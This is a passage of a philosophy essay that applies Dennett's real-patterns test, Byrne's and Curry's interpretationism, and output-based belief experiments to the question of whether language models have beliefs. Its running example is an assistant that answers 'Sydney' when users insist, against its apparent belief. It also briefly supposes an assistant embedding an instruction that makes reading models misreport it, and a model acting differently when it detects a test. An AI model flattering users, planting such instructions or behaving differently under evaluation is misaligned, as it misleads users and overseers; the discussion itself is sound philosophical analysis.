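The reply to Nozick depends on the claim that the pattern in human behaviour is really there. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for this, based on how much information, measured in bits, it takes to describe something. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

His example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, in ten rows of ninety. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of neat vertical bars, a much shorter description can say that each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones. If random errors have changed a few dots, the description can add a list of exceptions. The list grows with the number of errors, until the description is no shorter than listing every dot.

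Dennett takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them, whether or not anyone can come up with it. The description has to belong to a general system, which rules out calling the picture "F" and transmitting a single letter. A system that named every possible picture of 900 dots would need names as long as the lists they replaced.

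This gives Dennett a better answer to Nozick than the contest does, because a shorter description can exist whether or not the Martians need one.

He also describes a world in which anyone can do what the Martians do, John Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on will be on, and every other cell will be off. Anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly by applying this rule. Yet a vast arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess against itself. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid would do next by working out a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly, but her method would still work even though everyone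 had access to a complete physics of the grid.

### The Canberra replies in bits

Suppose the tester in the Canberra example wants to send the 1,000 replies, each either "Canberra" or "Sydney", to a colleague who already has the prompts. Listing the replies takes 1,000 bits.

The tester could instead send the hypothesis that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra but wants to agree with users. The colleague would then expect "Canberra" after a plain question and "Sydney" after insistence. Suppose 30 replies don't fit. The number of bits needed to say which 30 they are is

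log₂ C(1000, 30) ≈ 190

where C(1000, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 replies out of 1,000, about 2.4 × 10^57. Another 10 bits state that there are 30 exceptions. The tester also has to send the hypothesis itself, at 8 bits per character.

| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all the replies | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| "It believes Canberra but wants to agree with users" | 400 | 200 | 600 |
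| "Says Sydney if pressed, else Canberra" | 296 | 200 | 496 |

The belief hypothesis saves 400 bits, so on Dennett's test it describes a real pattern. With more than about 144 exceptions, it would save nothing. But the rule in the last row makes the same predictions, is even shorter, and doesn't mention belief. These 1,000 replies are therefore evidence of a pattern, but they don't establish that it is a pattern of belief.

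The belief hypothesis does better when the tester asks more questions about the capital. Suppose the tester asks whether it is on the coast, whether it has over two million people, and seven other questions that have different answers for Sydney and Canberra. The rule about saying "Sydney" doesn't cover these, so the tester needs a separate rule for each question, and ten rules of this length take about 3,000 bits. The belief hypothesis still takes 400 bits, if the assistant's answers keep fitting it. A tester combining the ten rules into one would probably write that the assistant answers as if the capital were Canberra unless pressed, which is already close to attributing a belief.

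The 400 bits don't include the knowledge the colleague needs of where the two cities are and how someone who wants to agree with people behaves. Writing that down would take far more than 1,000 bits. Human interpreters already have this knowledge and use it to interpret everyone they meet, so one more message doesn't have to include it. Martians who had never interpreted anybody would have to acquire it first. That wouldn't be worthwhile for one assistant's replies about Australia, but it might be for the whole of human behaviour.

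The number of exceptions real models produce is an empirical question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the intentional stance as often helpful with language models, but warns that their beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. Each shift in belief that the interpreter can't explain is another exception. But Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report that a single inferred degree of belief predicts many of a capable model's other answers.

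### Patterns in behaviour and patterns inside

A short description of a model's replies doesn't show that anything inside the network has the same structure. Dennett thinks people confuse two empirical claims. The first is that behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of belief and desire, which he considers established beyond doubt for humans. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces it, with a separate inner state for each belief. Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if this second pattern exists. Dennett thinks some version of the second claim may well be true, but that beliefs don't depend on it.

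*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to language in brains and neural networks and repeats one of his examples. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief.

An example from Christopher Peacocke, discussed by Byrne, makes Dennett's position harder to accept. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical person would do in every situation, so the body behaves exactly as a person would. The intentional stance would predict its behavior perfectly, so it is a believer by Dennett's definition. Peacocke says it is only a puppet. Byrne finds this debatable and suggests that the distance to Mars may be misleading us, since shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull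 should make no difference.

A language model doesn't work like the puppet, whatever the right verdict on the puppet is. There are far too many possible prompts for any network to store a reply to each, so the model's weights must produce replies without storing them all. That isn't enough to satisfy Fodor, since a network can do this without having a separate state for each belief.

### Running a copy

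Someone who has a model's weights can predict its output much as the Martians predict people's behavior. She loads the weights onto another computer, enters the same prompt and reads off the probability of each possible next token. If the copy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, she can expect the original, running with the same settings, to answer "Sydney" about 97 times in 100. To get the probability of a longer reply, she multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. She doesn't have to suppose that the model believes anything, or even know what the words mean.

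This is closer to Dennett's design stance than to his physical stance. She assumes that both computers will do the arithmetic correctly, and would need physics only if one of them overheated.

The example shows that anyone with the weights can predict a model's replies without attributing beliefs to it. This weakens one argument for attributing them. Dennett says that the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict people, animals and computers. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald give as a reason for attributing a desire for coffee that nobody could do the atomic physics needed to predict the behaviour. But a computer can do the calculation for a language model in seconds. If a prediction is tractable whenever a computer can easily derive it, the weights are a tractable way to predict the model, and a more accurate one than any hypothesis about its beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald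 could reply that they mean predictions a person can derive by reasoning. But then whether a system has beliefs would depend partly on human limitations, which was Nozick's complaint.

The example doesn't show that the model has no beliefs. The rule of the Game of Life predicts every cell of a grid that runs a chess program, and the program is still playing chess. The weights are also a much longer description than the belief hypothesis. A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up more than a trillion bits, compared with 600 for the belief hypothesis and its exceptions. But the weights cover the replies to every prompt anyone could enter, and they are an extremely short description of all those replies. So both the weights and the belief hypothesis can describe real patterns.

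Running a copy also fails to show that very different systems could behave the same way, which is what the Martians missed about the broker. Suppose the company retrains its assistant and a competitor builds one with entirely different weights, and both new assistants also say "Canberra" when asked plainly and "Sydney" when pressed. A copy of the old model would give no reason to expect this. Explaining the old model's replies by a belief about Canberra and a desire to please would give some reason, since many different sets of weights could fit that explanation.

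Chalmers considers the objection that we could predict and explain AI systems without attributing attitudes to them. He agrees that this may be possible in principle and that explanations based on a system's algorithm will often give better predictions. But he thinks that people may not be able to understand these explanations, that they leave out why the system acted as it did, and that they may miss generalisations. He concludes that both kinds of explanation are useful and that neither is uniquely best.

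The first weakness reflects human limits, since a superhuman interpreter might have no trouble understanding the algorithm. The second assumes that the system acted for a reason, which someone who denies that models have attitudes will reject. The third, missing a generalisation, carries more weight because it doesn't depend on the interpreter's abilities and can be checked. The tester can see whether a hypothesis about belief predicts the replies to new questions, or the replies of a retrained model. But successful predictions support only what Chalmers calls generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. Whether these are beliefs in the ordinary sense depends on whether Dennett is right that there is nothing more to belief than being predictable in this way.

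### A superhuman interpreter of language models

Suppose an interpreter could understand a language model's weights as easily as an engineer understands a thermostat. On the judgement-dependent version of interpretationism, its opinion on whether today's models have beliefs would not settle the matter, because the ideal interpreter in that version is an idealised human. Byrne notes that this seems to rule out believers whose language no human could interpret. The best-theory version has no such restriction, and the interpreter's opinion would be evidence of which patterns exist, including patterns that people cannot see.

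The interpreter might find the same pattern people find. It would notice that a model's answers about Canberra, its airport and its distance from the coast all fit one short hypothesis, and that models with different weights share this pattern. Belief would then be as objective as Dennett says, since an interpreter without our limitations would detect it too. The interpreter might still deny that a model had a belief in some cases. Dennett says that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. An assistant that changes its answers under pressure could be a similar case, even if its answers to plain questions show a clear pattern.

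The interpreter might instead find that a pattern other than belief predicts better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the hypothesis that language models accept claims without believing them. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on. A lawyer, for example, may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Practical stakes can change what someone accepts, but only evidence should change what they believe. If the assistant's answers changed with the stakes but not with new evidence about Australia, the interpreter would predict them better by assuming it accepts that the capital is Sydney than by assuming it believes this.

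Interpretationists would disagree about what follows from such a discovery. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than belief and desire that people will stop describing one another in those terms. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to use, and that engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes although Einstein's is more accurate. On his test, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list. A better pattern therefore wouldn't make the belief pattern unreal, and Dennett allows that the same data may contain several real patterns. On Lederman and Mahowald's approach, a better hypothesis can rule beliefs out. They deny that ELIZA has beliefs because the lookup-table hypothesis explains its behaviour better, and a superhuman interpreter might have a hypothesis that explained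 a language model's behaviour better than beliefs do. People would then have been wrong to attribute beliefs to the model, though understandably so, like the animist who thought that apples wanted to fall.

Finally, an interpreter that could calculate every reply directly and without effort might have no use for patterns, because it would gain nothing from a shorter description. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and an interpreter like this would never need to approximate. Dennett considers beings who don't predict, observe or communicate, and says he can't see why we would call them intelligent, but that doesn't cover an interpreter that predicts everything exactly. Such an interpreter might apply the concept of belief to itself, as Dennett thinks it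 must, but never to a language model. Its lack of interest wouldn't be evidence either way about whether the model had beliefs, because the 600-bit description of the Canberra replies would be just as short if nobody used it.

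## Whether belief is relative to the interpreter

Two people who study the same assistant may each find a different useful pattern in its replies. One concludes that the assistant believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the other concludes that it doesn't. If a system believes whatever an interpreter attributes to it, the assistant seems both to have this belief and to lack it. An interpretationist can avoid the contradiction by saying that there is no fact about what the assistant believes, or that it has the belief for one interpreter and lacks it for the other. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about what the assistant believes, and that it doesn't vary with the interpreter, will see either answer as a reason to reject interpretationism.

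In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a view on which belief is relative to the interpreter. On this view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have style or talent, and the answer begins with "it all depends on what you're interested in". Confusingly, he calls this view "interpretationism", though he adds that no serious theorist holds it in such a bald form. The claim that a system believes what its best interpretation attributes to it doesn't obviously lead to this view, because "best" may rule out all interpreters but one.

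### Why interpreters disagree

When two interpreters disagree, often one has seen less than the other. *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (Curry, 2021) gives the example of George, who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. He refuses meat in front of her and denounces factory farming, so she concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. A friend who had watched him eat burgers at home would rightly disagree with her.

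Interpreters may also differ in method, for example in how charitable they are. But if one method is better, the interpreter who uses the worse one can be mistaken.

Other disagreements come from different ideas of what it is to believe something. In Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), a priest and a deacon discuss a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but who also asks awkward questions about the resurrection and says in Bible study that she isn't sure about Easter. The two men agree about everything she thinks, feels and does, so more evidence about her would not help them agree on whether she believes in the resurrection. The deacon says that she disbelieves in it, because he expects believers to accept the Church's teaching without resistance. The priest says that she believes in it, because he regards thoughtful participation in the life of the Church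 as the surest sign of belief.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton finds a similar disagreement about language models. When a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", people rely on the answer, draw conclusions from it and correct the model if it is wrong. Leighton thinks most philosophers accept these facts but disagree about whether the model has said anything, because some theories of meaning require a speaker with certain intentions and others require causal links to the world or a biological function. Leighton is writing about speech and assumes that models have no beliefs. But a representationalist and an interpretationist could disagree about belief in the same way, even if they agreed about every reply and every activation.

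Finally, two interpreters might have the same evidence, method and concept of belief, and still reach different hypotheses that explain the subject equally well. Such ties might support relativism, as might disagreements over concepts. Disagreements caused by missing evidence or poor reasoning do not, because at least one of the interpreters is ignorant or wrong.

### Byrne's biconditional

The judgement-dependent version of interpretationism may look especially open to the charge of relativism, because it connects what a system believes with somebody's verdict. Byrne formulates it roughly as follows:

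x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information, supposing there were one, would tend to judge that x believes that p.

The judgement-dependent view holds that every biconditional ("if and only if" claim) of this form is true a priori. The "right information" excludes what x believes.

Byrne explains why this isn't relativism by comparing it with the moral theory that something is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. On this theory, someone from another society who disagrees with the observer is mistaken. Byrne also suggests modelling the observer on human beings as they actually are, so that the same things would still have been good if people had made different moral judgements. Similarly, no chatbot would gain a belief if the public came to think that every chatbot had beliefs. Neither Nadia nor a user who has read one reply is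 an ideal interpreter.

Two ideal interpreters might still disagree, and Byrne would count this as a case of indeterminacy. He considers an objection about two people who are physical duplicates in identical surroundings. If either interpretation is acceptable, an interpreter could apparently attribute a belief to one and not the other. Byrne answers that the interpreter should say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have the belief. By the same reasoning, an interpreter must give the same verdict on two copies of a model with the same text and activations, at least if their surroundings are also the same.

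### Confusing rays and unobserved believers

The biconditional therefore avoids relativism, but Byrne argues that it is false. He imagines a believer who gives off rays that confuse any nearby homely interpreter (an idealised ordinary observer), so that she would miss many of his beliefs. Asking what she would conclude if he didn't give off the rays doesn't solve the problem, because his beliefs might then be different. A law of nature might make certain beliefs produce the rays, or he might believe, on good evidence, that he gives off rays, which he would not believe if he didn't.

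Text could affect an AI interpreter in a similar way. Suppose an assistant ends its replies with an instruction that causes any language model reading them to report that the assistant has no beliefs. A developer can delete the instruction from the transcript before another model reads it, without changing what the assistant believed when it wrote the reply. The homely interpreter can't avoid the rays in this way, because she has to observe her subject. Byrne accepts that the rays are not a problem for Davidson's radical interpreter, who can work from records.

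Some believers might also be invisible, too small for any microscope, or so large that nobody could see more than a small part of them. We could give the homely interpreter extraordinary powers of perception, but believers could have such powers too. With them, the believer who is sure that nobody is observing him would notice if the interpreter tried to.

Byrne considers a repair, modelled on the philosopher Crispin Wright's work, that covers only what the subject would believe if an ideal interpreter were present. This deals with the believer who would notice the interpreter and whose beliefs may change when she arrives. But it leaves out what people believe when nobody is interpreting them, and the rays would still confuse an interpreter who was present. If a language model behaved differently whenever it detected a test, the repaired biconditional would cover only what the model believed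 during tests.

These examples are far-fetched, but the judgement-dependent view is supposed to be true a priori, so it has to hold for every possible believer. An interpretationist who claimed only that good interpreters are usually right about what people believe could ignore these examples.

### An interpreter modelled on human beings

Because the ideal interpreter is an idealised human being, the biconditional seems to imply that nobody could have beliefs in a language that humans could not interpret. Davidson argued for this conclusion. Byrne suspects that an argument against it can be built from Davidson's paper, and that argument would count against Davidson's whole view.

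Suppose two language models designing a bridge exchanged messages in a code of their own, too complicated for any human to learn. If the bridge stood, and each model adjusted its part of the design in response to the other's messages, we would have some reason to think the messages expressed beliefs about the bridge. It would be odd if they failed to express beliefs just because humans couldn't learn the code. A defender could give the ideal interpreter a better memory and more time, but the less human she becomes, the harder it is to say what she would judge.

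Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, argues that what an interpreter can find out doesn't limit what a subject believes. Our eyes can't detect ultraviolet light, but we would still say that bees see ultraviolet colours, because we would rely on what we know about optics. Once an interpreter may use optics, Ball sees no principled way to exclude any other fact as evidence.

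### Interpreters who need interpreting

Attributing a belief to someone involves making a judgement, so an interpreter must have beliefs herself. If nobody has beliefs until someone interprets them, she needs a second interpreter, who needs a third, and so on without end. The chain might instead form a loop, as when a developer uses two language models to report on each other's beliefs. If each model has beliefs only because the other attributes some to it, it is hard to see how either could have any.

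The philosopher Robert Williams raises this worry about Dennett in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). Ball quotes him warning of "a morass of circularities" if one person's beliefs depend on another person's perspective, which consists partly of beliefs. Williams therefore reads Dennett as describing how people attribute beliefs, not what beliefs are, but Ball thinks this is a misreading.

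Byrne's biconditional does not lead to this regress, because it doesn't make anyone's belief the product of someone else's judgement. Similarly, a polygon has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but neither fact has to be settled before the other. Byrne points out that the biconditional mentions belief on both sides, since the interpreter's judgement is itself a belief. He takes this as a reason to deny that the view explains what beliefs consist in. The biconditional therefore doesn't explain why a language model does or doesn't have beliefs.

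Byrne also describes a regress that the interpreter could face. Suppose the puppet in Peacocke's example lacks beliefs because thinking Martians control it. The interpreter then has to find out whether the Martians think, but they might be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians. An assistant controlled by a second model, which was itself controlled by a third, would raise the same problem. Byrne thinks the interpreter can avoid the regress because the puppeteers are not essential to the example.

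Ball reports another reply from Tad Zawidzki, who develops Dennett's view. He holds that to have beliefs is to behave in the kind of pattern that human interpreters detect. An interpreter's own behaviour shows such a pattern too, and other interpreters could detect it. Since the patterns exist whether or not anybody has detected them, nobody has to be the first interpreter.

### Privileging one interpreter

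The most direct reply to relativism is to say whose interpretation counts. Curry compares three proposals. Davidson favours the interpretation that makes the subject most intelligible as a rational agent, and Dennett favours the one that best predicts the subject's behaviour. Bruno Mölder, in a 2010 book, favours what ordinary members of the community would attribute on the public evidence, provided there is no good reason to revise the attribution. The priest or the deacon could be wrong by any of these standards.

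Mölder rejects ideal interpreters because no ordinary person is one, so ordinary attributions would never meet the standard. But he doesn't specify which community sets the standard in a given case. For the parishioner, it could be the congregation, the diocese or everyone who attributes beliefs. For an assistant, it could be the people who built it or the people who use it. If the users were all as trusting as the person who talked to ELIZA, they would attribute beliefs too freely.

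Curry objects to all three proposals, arguing that people attribute beliefs for many purposes and that no single standard need serve them all. Curry also cites research suggesting that people in different cultures, and even in different groups within one culture, have different ideas of what someone with a given belief is like. Anyone who privileges one interpreter therefore has to justify the choice.

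Curry explains that Davidson's justification comes from communication. When the priest and the deacon argue, each has to recognise that they share a world, so they must agree that one of them is wrong about the parishioner. But this conclusion doesn't follow, because two people can share a world and agree about all the hairs on a man's head even when there is no fact about whether he is bald.

### Temperature scales

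An interpretationist may instead treat some disagreements as cases of indeterminacy, which Davidson considers harmless. In "What is Present to the Mind?", a 1989 essay that Dennett quotes, he points out that air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius. The two numbers don't conflict, and the choice between them doesn't make temperature any less real. Davidson thinks we can likewise describe another person's thoughts equally well with different sentences of our own.

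The comparison works for temperature because the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts every Celsius reading into a Fahrenheit reading, so switching scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze.

Some interpretations of Lewis's Karl differ only in scale. Suppose one interpreter says getting wet would be a loss of 10 for Karl and carrying an umbrella a loss of 2, while another says the losses are 100 and 20. On both interpretations, Karl will take his umbrella whenever he thinks the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. Because the second interpreter has only multiplied every number by ten, no behaviour could count in favour of one interpretation over the other.

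A third interpreter says the losses are 100 and 2. On this view, Karl will take his umbrella whenever he thinks the chance of rain is above 2 per cent. If he thinks it is 10 per cent, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella behind is 10, so he should take it. On the first interpretation, the expected loss is only 1, which is less than the loss from carrying the umbrella, so he should leave it. The two interpretations predict different actions, and a change of units can't reconcile them.

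Two interpreters can agree about behaviour and still differ by more than a choice of scale. Curry notes that the priest and the deacon agree about everything the parishioner would do, but they count different sets of dispositions as belief in the resurrection. They would give the same verdict on most other parishioners, so no fixed formula converts the priest's verdicts into the deacon's.

### Dennett's rival interpreters

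Dennett rejects the temperature comparison because he thinks two equally good interpretations can disagree about what someone will do. He first imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as random noise, so he makes fewer errors but does more work for each prediction. Brown might say that his pattern is the real one. Jones can reply that the simpler pattern earns him as much or more, because it leaves him time to place more bets.

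Dennett then has the two men interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in general outline but not on every point. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if Brown is right, this doesn't show that Brown had the better interpretation. Jones can count his own wrong prediction as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what Ella would order for dinner. Each may go on winning some of the bets on which they disagree without finding anything in the results that would help him improve his account.

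Dennett agrees that a closer look at Ella just before the event would favour Brown, but says that an observer who looked that closely would have given up the intentional stance for the design stance or the physical stance. He also denies that interpreters can explain away everything. An account is wrong if it requires Ella to think that the bullets are chocolates wrapped in foil, and then needs another odd belief to explain that one.

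Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour and no deeper fact about which describes her beliefs. An observer would choose between them on practical grounds. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, there is no hidden fact about which it believes. Davidson disagreed with Dennett. According to Curry, Davidson thought two conflicting interpretations could not make a person equally intelligible, even if they predicted equally well.

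Dennett shows that such a tie is possible, but a single event in Ella's life is weak evidence of one. Nobody can repeat the evening to see how often she would make the same decision, but a tester can restart a language model from the same point a thousand times. Many apparent ties between interpretations of a model will therefore disappear with more testing, and a few conversations are too little evidence for an interpreter to claim indeterminacy. *Measuring the Mental*, an article defending Davidson's comparison, similarly distinguishes indeterminacy from a theory that the available data don't yet settle.

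### Two hypotheses about the Canberra replies

The tester's 1,000 replies could produce the kind of tie Dennett describes. Suppose that in 450 of the 500 conversations where the user insisted on Sydney, the user gave a reason, such as that the parliament had moved. In the other 50, the user only repeated that the capital was Sydney.

One interpreter hypothesizes that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra but wants to agree with users. This predicts "Sydney" in all 500 conversations. Another interpreter hypothesizes that the assistant is honest but that any reason can persuade it. This predicts "Sydney" in the 450 conversations with a reason and "Canberra" in the 50 without one. In those 50, the assistant answered "Sydney" 30 times and "Canberra" 20 times. Both hypotheses also fail on the same 10 other replies, so the first has 30 exceptions in total and the second has 40.

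Specifying which 40 of the 1,000 replies are exceptions takes log₂ C(1000, 40) ≈ 238 bits, 48 more than specifying 30. Stating the number of exceptions takes 10 bits in both cases. But the hypothesis with 40 exceptions is six characters shorter, which saves 48 bits and offsets the increase.

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It believes Canberra but wants to agree with users" | 400 | 30 | 200 | 600 |
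| "It is honest, but any reason can persuade it" | 352 | 40 | 248 | 600 |

The two hypotheses tie on length, but the exact tie depends on the wording. Deleting the comma would save 8 bits, so a difference of a few bits should not settle what the assistant believes. Both hypotheses describe real patterns by Dennett's test. Someone who bet a pound at even odds on every reply would win a net £940 with the first hypothesis in the table and £920 with the second. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on whether a short computer program could interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

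The hypotheses predict different actions, so the difference between them isn't one of scale. Suppose a user gives the assistant a reason to think that Australia's capital is Sydney, then asks it to fill in the capital on a form that only a government official will read. An assistant that merely wanted to agree with the user would have little reason to write "Sydney", but one that the user had persuaded would write it.

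The tester can run this 1,000 times. If the assistant writes "Canberra" on 950 of the forms, anyone who bet that it had changed its mind will lose heavily, and the two hypotheses were tied originally only because there was too little evidence. If the results are again mixed, with each hypothesis still succeeding where the other fails, the case for indeterminacy is stronger.

Even two interpreters who agreed about every future reply could disagree about which replies were mistakes. Dennett mentions two people who predict a machine's behaviour identically but disagree about what program it is running, and so about when it makes an error. He thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running. In the 50 conversations without a reason, the interpreter who thinks the assistant wants to agree will count the 20 "Canberra" replies as lapses, while the other will count the 30 "Sydney"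 replies as lapses.

### Truth relative to an interpreter

Curry accepts a form of relativism. The parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's idea of that belief, but not relative to the deacon's, and there is no contradiction in this. Curry compares belief to colour. A ripe raspberry may be a dull red relative to a person's eyes and a brighter red relative to a bear's, and neither sees it wrongly. It is also an objective fact that the parishioner has the belief relative to the priest's idea, and the deacon could come to accept this fact without changing his own idea of the belief.

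Making belief relative to the interpreter seems to rule out mistakes, because an interpreter's attributions would always be true for that interpreter. Curry replies that whether someone has a belief depends on the interpreter's idea of that belief, not on her judgement about whether he has it. For example, Nadia's idea of someone who thinks eating meat is wrong includes avoiding meat when alone. George eats meat when alone, so he lacks the belief even relative to her idea, and she is wrong to attribute it to him. George can have or lack a belief without anyone judging whether he does, as long as someone has an idea of that belief. Curry's reply also helps with Byrne's confusing rays, which distort an interpreter's judgement without affecting whether the believer fits her idea of someone with the belief.

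If the deacon later adopts the priest's idea, the parishioner will believe in the resurrection relative to the deacon, though nothing about her has changed. Curry accepts this and adds that the deacon's earlier verdict was also true. The result is harder to accept for ELIZA. Someone might think that believing a claim is just stating it in reply to a question. Relative to that idea, ELIZA could have beliefs. A critic could call the idea unhelpful but could not call the attribution false.

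Curry does set a limit by requiring the interpreter's idea of belief to be about taking the world to be a certain way. If the priest tested for belief in the resurrection by checking whether people supported the right football team, that would not be a test of belief. But the person impressed by ELIZA could claim to meet this condition. Curry also expects serious clashes to be rare, because imitation, teaching and social pressure give people similar ideas of belief. This is less reassuring when people interpret language models, because they developed those ideas by interpreting one another.

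The relativism may also matter less than it first seems. Curry suggests that if the priest and the deacon described the parishioner in detail, they might agree that she had a sceptical but reverent attitude to the resurrection. They would then disagree only about whether to call it belief. Similarly, two people who disagreed about an assistant could agree on a full description of when it says "Sydney" and what it does afterwards.

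Krzysztof Poslajko objects that Curry's theory would do better without the interpreter. If George lacks the belief because he has the wrong dispositions, a theory of belief can apparently refer to the dispositions alone. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, answers that unless such a theory turns into a theory of the mind's inner workings, it provides no principled way to determine which dispositions make up which belief. On Curry's view, interpreters' ideas of belief determine this.

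### Doing without the interpreter

The best-theory version of interpretationism instead holds that the physical facts and the constraints on interpretation determine what someone believes. According to Ball, neither Lewis nor Williams gives the interpreter's own point of view any role in this. A disagreement between two interpreters therefore doesn't affect the subject's beliefs, just as a disagreement between two astronomers doesn't affect a planet's orbit. The regress doesn't arise either, because nobody needs another person's judgement in order to have beliefs.

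It is hard to say what makes a theory best without relying on some interpreter's preferences. Two people who weighed Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria differently, for example, could choose different theories. Lewis later suggested that some properties are more natural than others, that physics discovers the most natural ones, and that an interpretation of what thoughts are about should favour natural properties. Ball objects that this rarely helps, because people mostly think about things that play little role in physics. In an example he takes from Noam Chomsky, we call the liquid in the sea "water" but don't call tea "water", even though a cup of tea contains far less of other substances, so what counts as water depends partly on human interests.

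If interests matter, it also matters whose interests they are. Ball argues that an interpretation of a lion should reflect the lion's interests, not the interpreter's. This is harder to apply to a language model, which uses the word "tea" much as people do but has never wanted tea.

Ball finds a more limited role for the interpreter in an argument by John Hawthorne. Anyone interested in whether it is raining is also interested in whether it is true that it is raining, so every agent has an interest in truth. This makes it appropriate for any interpreter to attribute thoughts that can be true or false. Because all interpreters share this interest, it doesn't make a subject's beliefs relative to any of them. Ball concludes that we can't carry out interpretation in the language of physics alone, though beliefs may still depend entirely on physical facts.

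Hawthorne's argument gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis about the Canberra replies, since both attribute thoughts that can be true or false. If all the evidence still supported the two hypotheses equally, a best-theory interpretationist would have to say that it is indeterminate whether the assistant changes its mind when users give it reasons. The indeterminacy would be limited, because both hypotheses imply that the assistant believes the capital is Canberra until someone tells it otherwise.

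## Experiments on predicting models from their outputs

Two interpreters who disagree about a model can each claim that their hypothesis predicts it well, and only experiments can show who is right. Smolin and Wilder tested a simple version of the belief hypothesis. They used a statistical procedure with output-only access, which infers a single number from some of a model's answers about a case. They read this number as the model's degree of belief and checked whether it predicted the model's other answers about the same case.

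### One number for each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a short profile of a patient, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and judges whether he has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a certain player is one. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social science experiment and judges whether the first will produce the higher average response.

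The model answers 16 questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. In three, it estimates how likely the event is, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. In the other 13, it makes a decision. In the medical domain, one question is simply whether to screen the patient. Four tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least a given threshold (33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent). Four offer a bet on the disease, and four state how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

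The last 12 questions form matching sets of three. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking, on average, if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 10 per cent when r = 9. If missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, screening is also worthwhile when the probability that the patient is sick is above 10 per cent. A consistent decision-maker would therefore answer all three questions in a set the same way.

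The procedure gives each case a number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, it assumes that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model says yes, and Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) is the probability that it says yes if its degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The term αⱼ reflects how readily the model says yes to this question, and βⱼ reflects how strongly its answer depends on z. The model's decision threshold is the z at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, which is where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ.

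Suppose a model's threshold for screening is 10 per cent and β is 2. If z is 0.2, the model recommends screening about 84 per cent of the time, and if z is 0.05, about 18 per cent of the time. If β were 10, it would recommend screening almost always when z is 0.2 and almost never when z is 0.05.

When the question asks for a probability, the procedure assumes that the model's answer follows the distribution Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ), which has mean z and less scatter when φ is larger. If z is 0.2, answers will typically fall within about ten percentage points of it when φ is 15, and within about five when φ is 63. The two multiple-choice questions about likelihood use a formula similar to the one for decisions.

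Smolin and Wilder point out that one number could encode any behaviour if the formulas were flexible enough. They therefore require every β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They also assume that only z connects the model's answers about a case. If something else about the patient affected several answers at once, z alone would predict them less well.

They estimated α, β and φ from most of the cases and kept 20 per cent for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

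### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and used two measures of success. Concordance is the fraction of pairs of cases that the procedure puts in the right order, for example by giving a higher chance of screening to the patient for whom the model recommended it, and random guessing would score 0.5. R-squared is the proportional reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the model's average answer.

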